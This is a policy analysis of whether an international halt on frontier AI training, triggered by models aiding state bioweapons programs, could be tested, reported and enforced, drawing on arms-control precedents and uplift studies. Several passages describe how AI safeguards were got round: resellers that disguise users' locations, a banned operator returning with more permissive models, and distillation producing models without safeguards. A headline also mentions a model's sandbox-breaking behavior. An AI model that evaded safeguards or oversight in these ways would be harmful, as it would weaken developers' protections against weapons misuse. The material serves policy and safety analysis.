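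A halt triggered by uplift to non-state actors might sometimes also protect against state programs. If models help amateurs before they help experts, a halt meant to stop terrorists would come before any model was much use to a government laboratory. But this works only if the halt depends on what the model can do before the developer adds safeguards. If good filters are enough to avoid the halt, training continues, and a later model could help a state program that can get around them.

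The line between state and non-state actors is also blurred, sometimes on purpose, and the Khan network is the best example. Pakistan said it had uncovered and dismantled the network, which involved its own nationals. Datan doubts that Resolution 1540 would clearly have applied to Khan, because his business seems to have been closely tied to the Pakistani state, with the lines of authority deliberately obscured. The definition of a non-state actor depends on whether a government authorized the work, and often only that government knows whether it did and has strong reason to deny it.

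A government can also disguise a weapons program as civilian business, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat and South Africa with Project Coast. A rule about non-state actors would not have covered either, because both worked for their governments. A foreign supplier checking its customers might have seen only a drug company. An AI developer that sells access to a foreign biotechnology firm today has much the same difficulty telling whether the firm works for a state weapons program.

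Non-state actors can also have access to a state's resources. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, Ivins had the skills and equipment of a state laboratory but acted without the state's authority, so Resolution 1540 would treat him as a non-state actor. A test designed around amateurs would badly underestimate what someone like him could do.

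Proxies and stolen models add further complications. Paragraph 1 clearly forbids a government from giving a militia a model for weapons work, though someone would have to prove that the government had done it. If criminals steal a model's weights and sell them to a foreign weapons program, the thieves are non-state actors, but they are helping a state program. If the foreign government's spies steal the weights, the result is the same, but no non-state actor is involved.

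### Rules that do cover transfers to states

Governments restrict other states' access to weapons as well as terrorists'. BWC Article III and CWC Article I forbid parties to help other states obtain biological or chemical weapons. Export controls go further, because a government can refuse a sale on suspicion, without proving that the buyer has broken a treaty.

The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, is the main example for chemical and biological weapons. Governments founded it because of a state program. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment for the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s through ordinary trade. Australia invited other exporting countries to compare their rules, and they first met in 1985. The group now has 43 participants, including the European Union but not China or Russia.

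The participants keep common lists of chemicals, disease agents, toxins, equipment, and some related technology and software that can have both peaceful and military uses. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a license from its government, which considers who will receive the item and how they plan to use it. If one participant refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Participants also control exports of unlisted items when the exporter knows, or its government warns it, that the buyer may want them for chemical or biological weapons.

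The group has no treaty and cannot punish participants, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Even so, its members have shown for four decades that governments can plan around the possibility of a foreign state program without publicly proving that one exists. They can do this partly because a government gives up little by refusing a license and can later reverse the decision. A government would give up far more by halting frontier AI training, so it would want much stronger evidence than a licensing official needs.

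Resolution 1540 takes a little of this approach too. Paragraphs 1 and 2 name non-state actors, but paragraph 3 requires export and end-user controls to prevent proliferation of the weapons generally, without naming non-state actors. A state with no controls on sales to foreign weapons programs would therefore be failing in its duty. The Khan affair helps explain this requirement, since his suppliers had evaded such controls. The resolution thus covers how a foreign government might buy or smuggle what it needs, but not the weapons work it does at home.

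### What could Resolution 1540 add to a halt agreement?

Resolution 1540 could help most with national control of models. The 2004 resolution does not mention AI, but its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a national control list that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. If a government put the weights of a dangerous model on such a list, there would be a good argument that the duties in paragraph 3 applied to those weights.

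The Security Council only encouraged states to develop control lists and did not specify what to include. There is a precedent for listing model weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

If a government listed a model's weights, Resolution 1540 would require it to keep track of them and secure them during production, use, storage and transport. These stages apply well to AI, because a thief could copy the weights during training, while customers are using the model, or from a backup drive. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" protection, but each state decides what that means. A halt agreement could set a specific security standard.

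States could also use the resolution's reporting system for AI. By March 2026, 157 states had named a contact person for the resolution, and nearly every government had described its controls to the committee at least once. States could add a section to those reports explaining who may hold dangerous weights and what the penalties are for stealing them. The committee could also match countries that need help writing such rules with countries willing to provide it. This would reach states outside a halt agreement, where a company might otherwise move its models to avoid the rules.

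The committee is due to finish a comprehensive review of the resolution by December 2027, which gives governments an obvious chance to raise AI. But the committee is poorly equipped for a large new task. Security Council Report found in March 2026 that it had no chair and that three of its nine expert posts were vacant. Any committee member can block the experts' proposals. The United States wanted to give the experts more freedom, while Russia wanted to keep them under strict control.

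Resolution 1540 provides no basis for deciding when to halt training, because it has no test of what a model can do and no procedure for deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. The reports that states submit under it describe their laws, so a government could report excellent security for a model that its own weapons scientists were using. The resolution also gives other states no right to inspect the model or the laboratory.

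A new Council resolution under Chapter VII ordering states to halt training would bind every UN member. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, or veto its enforcement later. In 2004, Pakistan's ambassador complained that on nuclear weapons, the Council could not enforce the obligations of five members who also held the veto. Those five include the United States and China, the two countries whose frontier AI training a halt would most need to stop.

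## How much could AI add to a state weapons program?

How much a model could help a state depends on what the state lacks. A program short of knowledge could gain a great deal from expert advice, but one that is badly run, or can't produce and test a weapon, would gain less. Analysts disagree about which of these problems held past programs back the most, and this explains much of their disagreement about how much AI would help.

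### What limited past programs

The biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared five programs in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014): the large American and Soviet programs, the smaller Iraqi and South African ones, and Aum Shinrikyo's. She asked why some achieved so little when they could buy the materials and read the published science. Much of her answer is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Specialists who have it are scarce, and a program can lose it when a team breaks up.

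In the 1980s, the Soviet Union moved production of an existing weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received written procedures and experienced staff but still needed several years to make the weapon successfully.

Poor management wasted the specialists that programs did have. Iraq's leaders wanted quick results, which discouraged the slow work of finding out why something had failed. In South Africa, Wouter Basson controlled the money and told his scientists little about one another's projects, so few people could judge whether the whole effort made sense.

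Secrecy made learning harder. A scientist in a hidden program can't openly recruit colleagues or ask outside experts for help, and may not know what the work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that most Biopreparat researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, and that some learned the real purpose only after promotion into an inner circle.

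Production was a separate obstacle. Making a large amount of something that survives storage and works as a weapon is very different from making a small amount in a laboratory. It takes engineers and factory workers as well as biologists, and problems that a team has solved on a small scale can return on a larger one.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that people can put the tacit knowledge needed to make biological weapons into words, and that safety tests underestimate AI because they assume otherwise. They point to people who carried out complex technical work without formal training, including a Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives. They also found that three models from 2024 could give accurate instructions for a demanding laboratory task. But nobody carried out the task by following them,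 so the finding is more about the quality of the instructions than about what people could do with them.

A randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), came closer to testing the disagreement. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to work with harmless materials in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and today's models are much stronger than the ones tested.

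The result is also a poor guide to what a government could do, because scientists in a state program already have the years of laboratory practice that the novices lacked. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main thing that stops amateurs from using a model's advice, the same advice could help a state laboratory more.

### What might a model change?

AI could most obviously help a state by substituting for specialists it cannot recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats rare expertise as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, a program with money, laboratories and ordinary scientists might go much further with only the addition of a good enough model. But even with an excellent model, the program could still fail because its managers punished bad news, if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that organization matters as much as expertise.

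Anthropic reports that a group in northern Yemen used Claude instead of software engineers to write rocket guidance software. This is the best documented example of a weapons team using AI in place of specialists. The group gave different copies of Claude different jobs, such as writing or checking code. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Claude did work they would otherwise have had to hire people to do, but they still needed a working rocket and somewhere to launch it. Biology is probably harder for such a team, because a failed experiment can take weeks to diagnose.

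AI could also speed up the design of new weapons. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but not an entirely new virus, and that someone would still have to make whatever the software designed. The conclusion about viruses was soon outdated. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI had designed complete viruses, several of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect people out of the training data.

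Faster design matters less to a government that would settle for an existing weapon. Past programs worked mainly with agents that already existed, and states have known how to make nerve agents since the 1930s. A design tool is therefore more likely to change which weapons a state could have than whether it could have any.

A program that used AI might need fewer people and buildings, which would make it harder to discover because there would be fewer potential defectors and fewer sites for satellites to photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a program's purpose has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of exposure within a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 50 people, it is about 5 percent. The Soviet record suggests that the real risk per person was much lower, because a program with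 tens of thousands of staff went more than 14 years under the BWC before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. A smaller staff would still reduce the chance of exposure.

A model could also reduce the harm that secrecy does to learning. An isolated scientist could ask it the questions that colleagues in other countries would answer at a conference. But if the model runs on a foreign company's computers, the questions can reveal the program. Anthropic says that its users inadvertently disclose secrets, and it found the cases in its report partly by reading what they had typed. A government that wanted both advice and secrecy would need to run a model on its own computers.

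A state might not have to steal a strong AI model. Developers can use a stronger model's answers to train a cheaper model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on a large scale. According to Anthropic's research, a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even if the collected answers contain little biology, and it does not inherit Claude's safeguards. A state could also download a model whose developer had published the weights.

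AI assistance could allow more states to attempt a weapons program. A government that had never considered biological weapons because it lacked the experts might reconsider if a model made the project look feasible. This effect is especially hard to forecast because it depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government could start a program because it overestimated what a model could do, and the program might then fail for the same reasons earlier ones did.

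### The skeptical case

Skeptics point out that the states most able to make biological weapons already have experts, and that their reasons for holding back have little to do with a lack of knowledge. A contagious disease could spread to the attacker's own population. Even a weapon that does not spread may work too slowly or unpredictably to be much use in battle. A government that used one would risk severe retaliation, and one that already had nuclear weapons might gain little extra deterrence from biological ones. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because officials saw little military need for them.

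An article summarized by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory makes a version of this argument. It describes fears of a near-term biological arms race as overstated, because states have struggled to find effective military uses for biological weapons and would suffer politically from being associated with them. In this account, the danger comes from a few "persistent problem actors". AI may lower some barriers, but testing a weapon in realistic conditions and delivering it remain the largest.

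This is a strong argument against expecting many governments to start programs soon, but a weaker argument that AI would add little to existing programs. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its program after the United States had given up its own, so not every government shared American doubts about the weapons' military value. South Africa's program made poisons for killing individuals, a use for which battlefield reliability hardly matters. If a few governments have already accepted the political consequences, deterrence has failed to stop them from developing weapons, although it may still stop them from using any.

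Testing and delivery may limit how much AI could add. A model can predict how a weapon might behave, but a cautious military would want to see it work, and a large outdoor test is difficult to hide. AI might reduce the number of tests by helping scientists learn more from each one, but nobody outside a weapons program has good evidence about how many tests it would eliminate.

Most assessments from 2025 and 2026 examine whether AI helps people with little training, rather than state programs. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. They also found it difficult to judge how much physical obstacles still hold people back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*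 (2025) that novices with AI models were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task as those with only the internet.

### An invented example with three programs

Suppose three governments each try to develop a new mass-casualty weapon within five years. The top-tier program has leading scientists and a large budget. The moderate one has good laboratories and trained staff but lacks a few important specialists, and the aspiring one has political backing and little else. The figures in the table are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

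| Invented program | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with it | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top-tier** | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 1.1 times |
| **Moderate** | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 times |
| **Aspiring** | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 times |

The moderate program gains the most percentage points because it lacks something the model supplies and has everything needed to use the advice. The top-tier program could gain at most 30 points, even from a perfect model. The aspiring program's chances increase sixfold but remain low because it has nowhere to do the work and few people able to do it.

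The risk from each program also depends on how likely the government is to try and how much harm the weapon would do:

risk = chance of trying × chance of success × harm if it succeeds

If each government has a 5 percent chance of trying and all the weapons would be equally harmful, the chance that a weapon results with the model's help is 4 percent for the top-tier government (5% × 80%), 2.5 percent for the moderate one and 0.3 percent for the aspiring one. The top-tier program is still the greatest danger, and its lead would be larger if its weapon were more harmful than the others, which it probably would be.

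A halt that prevented the model from existing would reduce the top-tier government's figure only from 4 percent to 3.5 percent, because that government would probably succeed anyway. The moderate government's figure would fall from 2.5 percent to 1 percent, a reduction three times as large. So a halt would not necessarily do the most to restrain the program that gives the strongest reason to worry about states.

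These conclusions are sensitive to the assumptions. If the model also made the moderate government twice as likely to try, that government's figure would rise to 5 percent (10% × 50%), above the top-tier government's 4 percent. The table also counts only success or failure. A top-tier program that would have succeeded in year four might use the model to finish in year two, or to make a more harmful weapon, and neither gain would change its chance of success.

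### How close has anyone come to measuring this?

The nearest public evidence comes from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to the passages of its system card that thezvi quotes, 16 participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare-earth metals. They had 16 hours, and graders assessed their reports.

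The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, was 8.4 days. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the teams with Mythos 5.2 worked about seven and a half times as fast as they could have alone. Most of their members, 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the other, said they could not have finished in time without the model.

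The quality of the work was less impressive, and no report in the exercise so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analysis, but it overestimated how original its ideas were, misjudged which technical details mattered, and cited research only superficially related to the problem. These are failures of judgment, and judgment is the main thing a program would want from a world-leading specialist. The teams also had practical trouble with the software, so their scores may understate what the model can do.

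The low feasibility scores make the 15-day estimate hard to interpret. It measures how long people would need to write the same reports, and a state gains little by producing an unworkable plan in two days instead of three weeks. The estimate is also the graders' judgment, not the result of a timed comparison with teams that worked without the model.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, 2024) describes an older RAND exercise that did include such a comparison. Small teams planned a fictional attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person. Some teams could use an AI model and others had only the internet, and experts found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. This was a better design for measuring uplift, but the exercise tested models from 2023, so we can infer little from it about Mythos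 5.2.

Government institutes have published less about expert teams than about novices. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* lists AISI among the organizations that tested the model before release, but gives no biology results. An institute could have found something important and kept it secret for good reasons.

None of these exercises comes close to testing a state program, whose staff can work for years, try an idea and take the results back to the model when it fails. A two-day exercise leaves out that cycle. This could make the model look less useful than it is, because the team can't correct its mistakes, or more useful, because nobody discovers that the advice doesn't work. The exercise also leaves out production, testing and delivery, where skeptics expect most of the difficulty. The participants also lacked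 the classified records of an earlier weapons program, which some governments may still have.

MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision that the earlier Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. It wants the company to run larger human exercises, develop new tests with outside groups and commission independent risk assessments. These steps would improve the evidence about expert teams in general.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but doubts that this method would warn anyone in advance when a later model did. Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its decision. The number of days saved nearly doubled between two models without affecting the finding, so it is hard to tell whether a further doubling would.

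### The scientists Anthropic blocked in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases are some of the only public evidence of what researchers connected to governments ask a frontier model to do. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It called them "working scientists" and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

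The company did claim links to states, although it did not claim that any of the scientists belonged to a weapons program.

| Case | State link Anthropic described | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal to make a virus more harmful** | State-sponsored grant, for work at a military research institute | Later, help with editing research papers | Blocked the grant application |
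| **Plans for a virus with pandemic potential** | None stated, only a "credible institutional context" | Mostly clerical help with data and study design | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| **Grant application for other virus research** | State-associated laboratory | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| **Catalog and design of animal toxins** | State-supported research program | Helped build the catalog and design software | Mostly did not intervene |
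| **Redesign of several toxins** | National research program | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

All five projects could have had peaceful purposes. The third studied a change that makes a virus weaker, and the fourth explicitly aimed to develop medicines. State funding is weak evidence of a weapons program, since governments pay for a large share of ordinary biology. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them normal civilian science.

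Some details are more worrying. The users reached Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and some went through resellers that disguised their location, though they may simply have wanted a better model than the ones available at home. The scientist in the fifth case told Claude to keep descriptions of the materials vague in progress reports. A weapons scientist might do that, but so might someone protecting a discovery or following an employer's secrecy rules.

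According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than Anthropic's, and nothing the company published establishes that the scientists were developing weapons. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military institute's research was meant for a weapon.

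The word "blocked" also overstates what the safeguards achieved. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator of the platform in the first case returned within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In the last three cases, the filters mostly let the work proceed. Anthropic says this was by design in the two toxin cases, because its filters are mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe. They were not designed to catch a trained scientist working on something new.

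The cases are modest evidence of uplift. None involved Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and in the second the company judged that Claude had provided only limited help. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of tedious work, but grant writing was not why past weapons programs failed. The toxin cases come closer to real research assistance, though Anthropic does not estimate how much faster or better the work became. The cases are stronger evidence of demand, because they show that scientists at state institutions want American frontier models enough to disguise who they are. These scientists can also turn to other models when one refuses.

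Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably detect a user's intentions in advanced biology, and that it should offer its models' best biological abilities only to verified users. It already does this with Mythos 5.2. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetting applicants should keep out anonymous accounts and resellers, but it would work less well against a government that hid its program inside a genuine medical institute, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

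## Would states report that the trigger was met, and halt?

Public exercises reveal little about how much a model would help a state weapons program, so a halt agreement would have to rely on tests that governments run in secret. A government whose model met the trigger would have to tell its rivals and stop training. Reporting is probably the easier duty to evade, because outsiders might never learn that there was a result.

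### Who could run the test?

Testers can measure uplift to a state program only if they know what a state weapons team can do without the model. The people who know this best are veterans of former weapons programs and scientists in classified defense laboratories, who study the weapons to protect against them. The United States ended its offensive biological program in 1969, so few of its veterans are still alive. Russia's are younger, but other governments would hesitate to trust a test built on their advice.

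Britain and the United States each have an institute that could bring such experts together with AI developers. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with five major developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, says that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other departments can take part through a taskforce whose subjects included chemical and biological security when NIST announced it in 2024. So in principle, an American weapons expert can already question an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

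The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 employees, including weapons inspectors and people from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It publishes research and works with Britain's national security agencies. AISI says its work is too sensitive to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. For its first two years, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It later published an overview, and the biology findings highlighted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* were about people with little training.

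Neither institute appears to have published a test of uplift to a state program. A government that had run such a test would probably keep it secret, so the lack of publications is weak evidence that neither has run one.

A foreign government would also have reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality. NIST says the agreements help the US government understand "the state of international AI competition" as well as what the models can do. If CAISI also decides whether a model has met the trigger, rivals may suspect that this competition affects its decisions.

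### Could governments share the test?

A realistic uplift test would contain the problems that hold up experienced weapons scientists, along with correct answers for the graders. Together, these would be close to a guide for finishing a weapon. From the questions alone, a reader could learn which obstacles matter and infer which ones the country that wrote the test might have overcome. A careful government would therefore share only a score, which its rivals could not judge without seeing the questions.

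Each government could instead write its own secret test and run it on the other's model, but the testers would need a version with its safeguards off. American developers provide such versions to their own government. Providing one to Chinese weapons experts would give a foreign state the help that the agreement is supposed to prevent. The model's owner could supervise the session on its own computers, but it would then see the testers' questions.

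Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to find out how far Iraq had got in designing a bomb. In 1993 it had to check the announcement by South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, that his country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Many of the agency's inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, and showing them bomb designs could have spread the knowledge. So the IAEA brought in weapons specialists, mainly from states that already had the bomb, and restricted the most sensitive information to them.

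The UN Security Council took the same approach in December 2002, when Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programs. The five permanent members received the full text, while the ten elected members had to wait for a version without the passages that might help someone build a weapon.

These cases show that a small group can examine weapons secrets and share only its conclusion. As far as is publicly known, the specialists kept the secrets they saw. One leak of Iraqi material came from the US government, which posted captured documents on a public website in 2006 and took the site down after experts warned that some contained nuclear weapons information.

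Biology lacks several conditions that made this possible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, so their specialists had a lawful reason to know about bombs. The BWC recognizes no equivalent group, and a government that offered an expert with up-to-date knowledge of making biological weapons would have to explain where the expert had learned it. Leaks would also do more harm, because the ingredients of a biological weapon are much easier to get than the enriched uranium or plutonium a country needs to make use of a bomb design.

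The inspectors in South Africa could also check its account by comparing its stock of enriched uranium with years of production records. A model's ability to help a weapons program leaves no such material to measure. Iraq and South Africa were also unusual cases. Iraq had lost a war, while South Africa had given up its weapons voluntarily and destroyed most of the design documents before inspectors arrived. It would be much harder to persuade a major power to let foreign specialists examine a defense laboratory it was still using.

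### Why might a government hide the result?

Suppose the test works and a government learns that its model has met the trigger. Reporting this would reveal to rivals which model is most worth stealing and what its owner can now do.

Former American officials who support talks with China told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to talk, but also a reason for Beijing to say little, and the same applies with the countries reversed.

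Anthropic had much less at stake, but when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026 it still cited the temptation not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would be burdensome. Williams and Freund add that using the old policy's escape clause would have created a similar temptation. To carry on under that clause, the company would have had to argue that its model added little to the risk from other developers' models, and it would have had a motive to argue this even if it was false.

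A government might be able to avoid halting without lying. If its test results fell into what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", it could order another study, ask a second laboratory to repeat the first one's work, or wait for better methods. Every official involved could act defensibly while training continued for another year. This kind of delay is probably more likely than a cover-up and harder to prove.

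Anthropic's solution was to report risks without promising to pause because of them. This may have made it more candid about Mythos 5 than it would have been if its report had obliged it to stop training. But a halt agreement can't fully copy this solution, because a report that the trigger was met has to lead to a halt.

The country with the best model would have an incentive to report a crossing if it expected to lose its lead. Under the example clause, a crossing by one party's model stops training everywhere, so a report could stop the other countries from catching up. Those countries might then suspect that the report was a way to keep them behind.

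### When does honesty pay?

A small invented example shows how much depends on the chance of detection. A government whose model has met the trigger can report it and halt, or say nothing and continue. Count halting as worth 0. Continuing in secret is worth 10, and the government keeps that gain even if others find out later, because they can't take back what it has learned. If they do find out, it loses 30 through sanctions, lost trade and the collapse of the agreement. With *p* as the chance of detection, continuing is worth on average:

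10 − 30*p*

This is above zero when *p* is below one third, so a government that cares only about these numbers will halt only if it thinks the chance of detection is above one third. If detection also eliminated the gain of 10, the break-even point would fall to one quarter.

| Value of continuing | Cost if detected | Detection must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 17% |
| 10 | 30 | 33% |
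| 10 | 15 | 67% |
| 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 40 | 30 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even certain detection does not deter a state from continuing. This could plausibly happen. Leaders who believe that the next few models will decide which country dominates the century could easily want to continue more than they fear any sanctions. Large economies are also hard to punish, because sanctions on them hurt the countries that impose them.

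Monitoring also has to avoid false accusations, because they raise the detection rate needed to make honesty the better choice. American intelligence agencies were confident but wrong about Iraq's weapons programs in 2002, so a government might expect some risk of punishment even if it obeyed the rules. If that risk is 10 percent, halting is worth −3 on average, and the chance of catching a real violator has to exceed 43 percent.

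The example also leaves out how long detection takes. If monitors have a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation each year, they need four years to reach a total chance of 34 percent, while a frontier training run takes months. Slow detection can still deter leaders who expect to be in office when the violation is exposed. But much of the evidence about the Soviet and South African programs came out only after the people responsible had lost power.

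A violator would also choose what to hide. If it reported the crossing and then trained in secret, it would have to conceal a large computing project from countries that were looking for one. If it hid the test result, it could train in the open, because nobody would know it had a duty to stop. Suppose a violation is worth 10 if undiscovered and −20 if discovered, and outsiders have a 60 percent chance of discovering a secret training run but only a 5 percent chance of discovering a secret test result. Hiding the training then has an expected value of −8, and hiding the result has an expected value of +8.5. A government tempted to cheat would therefore hide the test result, even if surveillance of data centers were excellent.

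### What if the rival may be cheating too?

Now suppose that a rival may also be hiding that it has met the trigger. Continuing in secret is worth 10 if the rival is honest and 20 if the rival is cheating, because it then also keeps the rival from pulling ahead. If the government puts the chance that the rival is cheating at *q*, continuing is worth 10 + 10*q* − 30*p*.

| Believed chance that the rival is cheating | Detection must be more likely than |
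|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 58% |
| 100% | 67% |

If two such governments face each other and detection is more than 67 percent likely, both halt, whatever they think of each other. Below 33 percent, both continue, even if they trust each other completely. Between those figures, the outcome depends on whether each expects the other to comply. At 50 percent, for example, both halt if they expect compliance, but both continue if each thinks the other is more likely than not to be cheating.

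Alibek recalled that Soviet scientists believed in a secret American program, which fits this pattern. A suspicious government can break an agreement in what it sees as self-defense, and if the other side discovers the violation, it will feel justified in doing the same. The penalties for being caught may also be weaker, since a rival with its own secret program would struggle to lead a campaign for sanctions.

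### Defensive research, government training and outsiders

A government could also avoid halting by arguing that the rule does not apply. Its best excuse would be that its work is defensive, because the treaties judge such work by its purpose, and much of it looks the same as weapons work from outside. In September 2001, journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant capable of producing biological agents, had made and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and planned to recreate a more dangerous type of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported making. The agencies said they needed to understand what an enemy could do. Some arms control experts thought parts of the work broke the BWC or came close. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual forms that parties exchange.

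The plant was meant partly to find out what a small team could do with equipment bought on the open market. A good uplift test needs that sort of baseline, so a government sincerely trying to apply the halt clause might do work that its rivals would call a violation.

If the clause exempted defensive training, any government could label a weapons project defensive, much as the Soviet Union presented Biopreparat as a maker of medicines. Without an exemption, governments would have to stop building models that might help them develop vaccines or detect an attack. Many would refuse, and they would have a decent argument, especially if they suspected a neighbor of having such weapons.

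Training by governments is harder to observe than training by companies. A listed company has investors, customers and employees who talk to journalists, and it can face legal trouble for lying about delays. A defense ministry training a model on classified data can keep its budget, staff and results secret. The example clause covers such a model if it counts as "frontier", but a government might not need a new frontier model. It could train an existing one further on its own weapons records, or build a smaller model that handles only biology, like the ones that have designed viruses that infect bacteria. A rule written around the largest training runs could miss both.

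States outside the agreement would put pressure on the halt even if they had no weapons ambitions. They would catch up while the parties stood still, and a party that wanted to resume could cite their progress as a respectable reason. Anthropic gave much the same reason for refusing to promise a pause on its own. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the field. The pressure might therefore be manageable at first, but it would grow as the halt went on.

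### The case that states would comply

The optimistic case starts with the self-interest of strong states. A government with excellent weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps with work they can already do, but it becomes less safe if a dozen weaker governments can do the same work. Both it and its main rival therefore have reason to keep such models from spreading.

The NPT is the best precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of it together in the 1960s, while each had thousands of nuclear warheads to use against the other. Neither wanted more nuclear states, and Soviet leaders were especially worried about West Germany. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Security guarantees and the cost of a nuclear program are part of the reason, but the two rivals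 also cooperated for decades to limit the spread.

Still, the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their arsenals, which they went on to enlarge. The treaty shows that rivals will work together to restrain other countries, but it is much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves, and the strongest AI powers would lose the most by halting AI training. Their shared interest in restraining other countries would be a better basis for guarding model weights and controlling exports than for a halt.

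The two superpowers did agree to limit their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the year the BWC opened for signature. Each side monitored the other mainly by satellite. The Soviet Union violated that treaty as well, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was finished, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Soviet biological program survived those years largely because its laboratories looked ordinary in satellite images.

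A halt would probably be easier to check than a ban on weapons laboratories, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips, which need big buildings, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a town. Satellites can find such sites, and power companies and chip suppliers know about them. A country that promised to build no new computing sites would struggle to hide one.

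Satellite images can't show what the chips in a data center are doing. The same data center can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, so it could keep running during a halt on training. To tell the difference, monitors would need some access to the site or reliable records from the chips. Counting chips from abroad may also get harder, because American export records won't include the chips that China makes for itself. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

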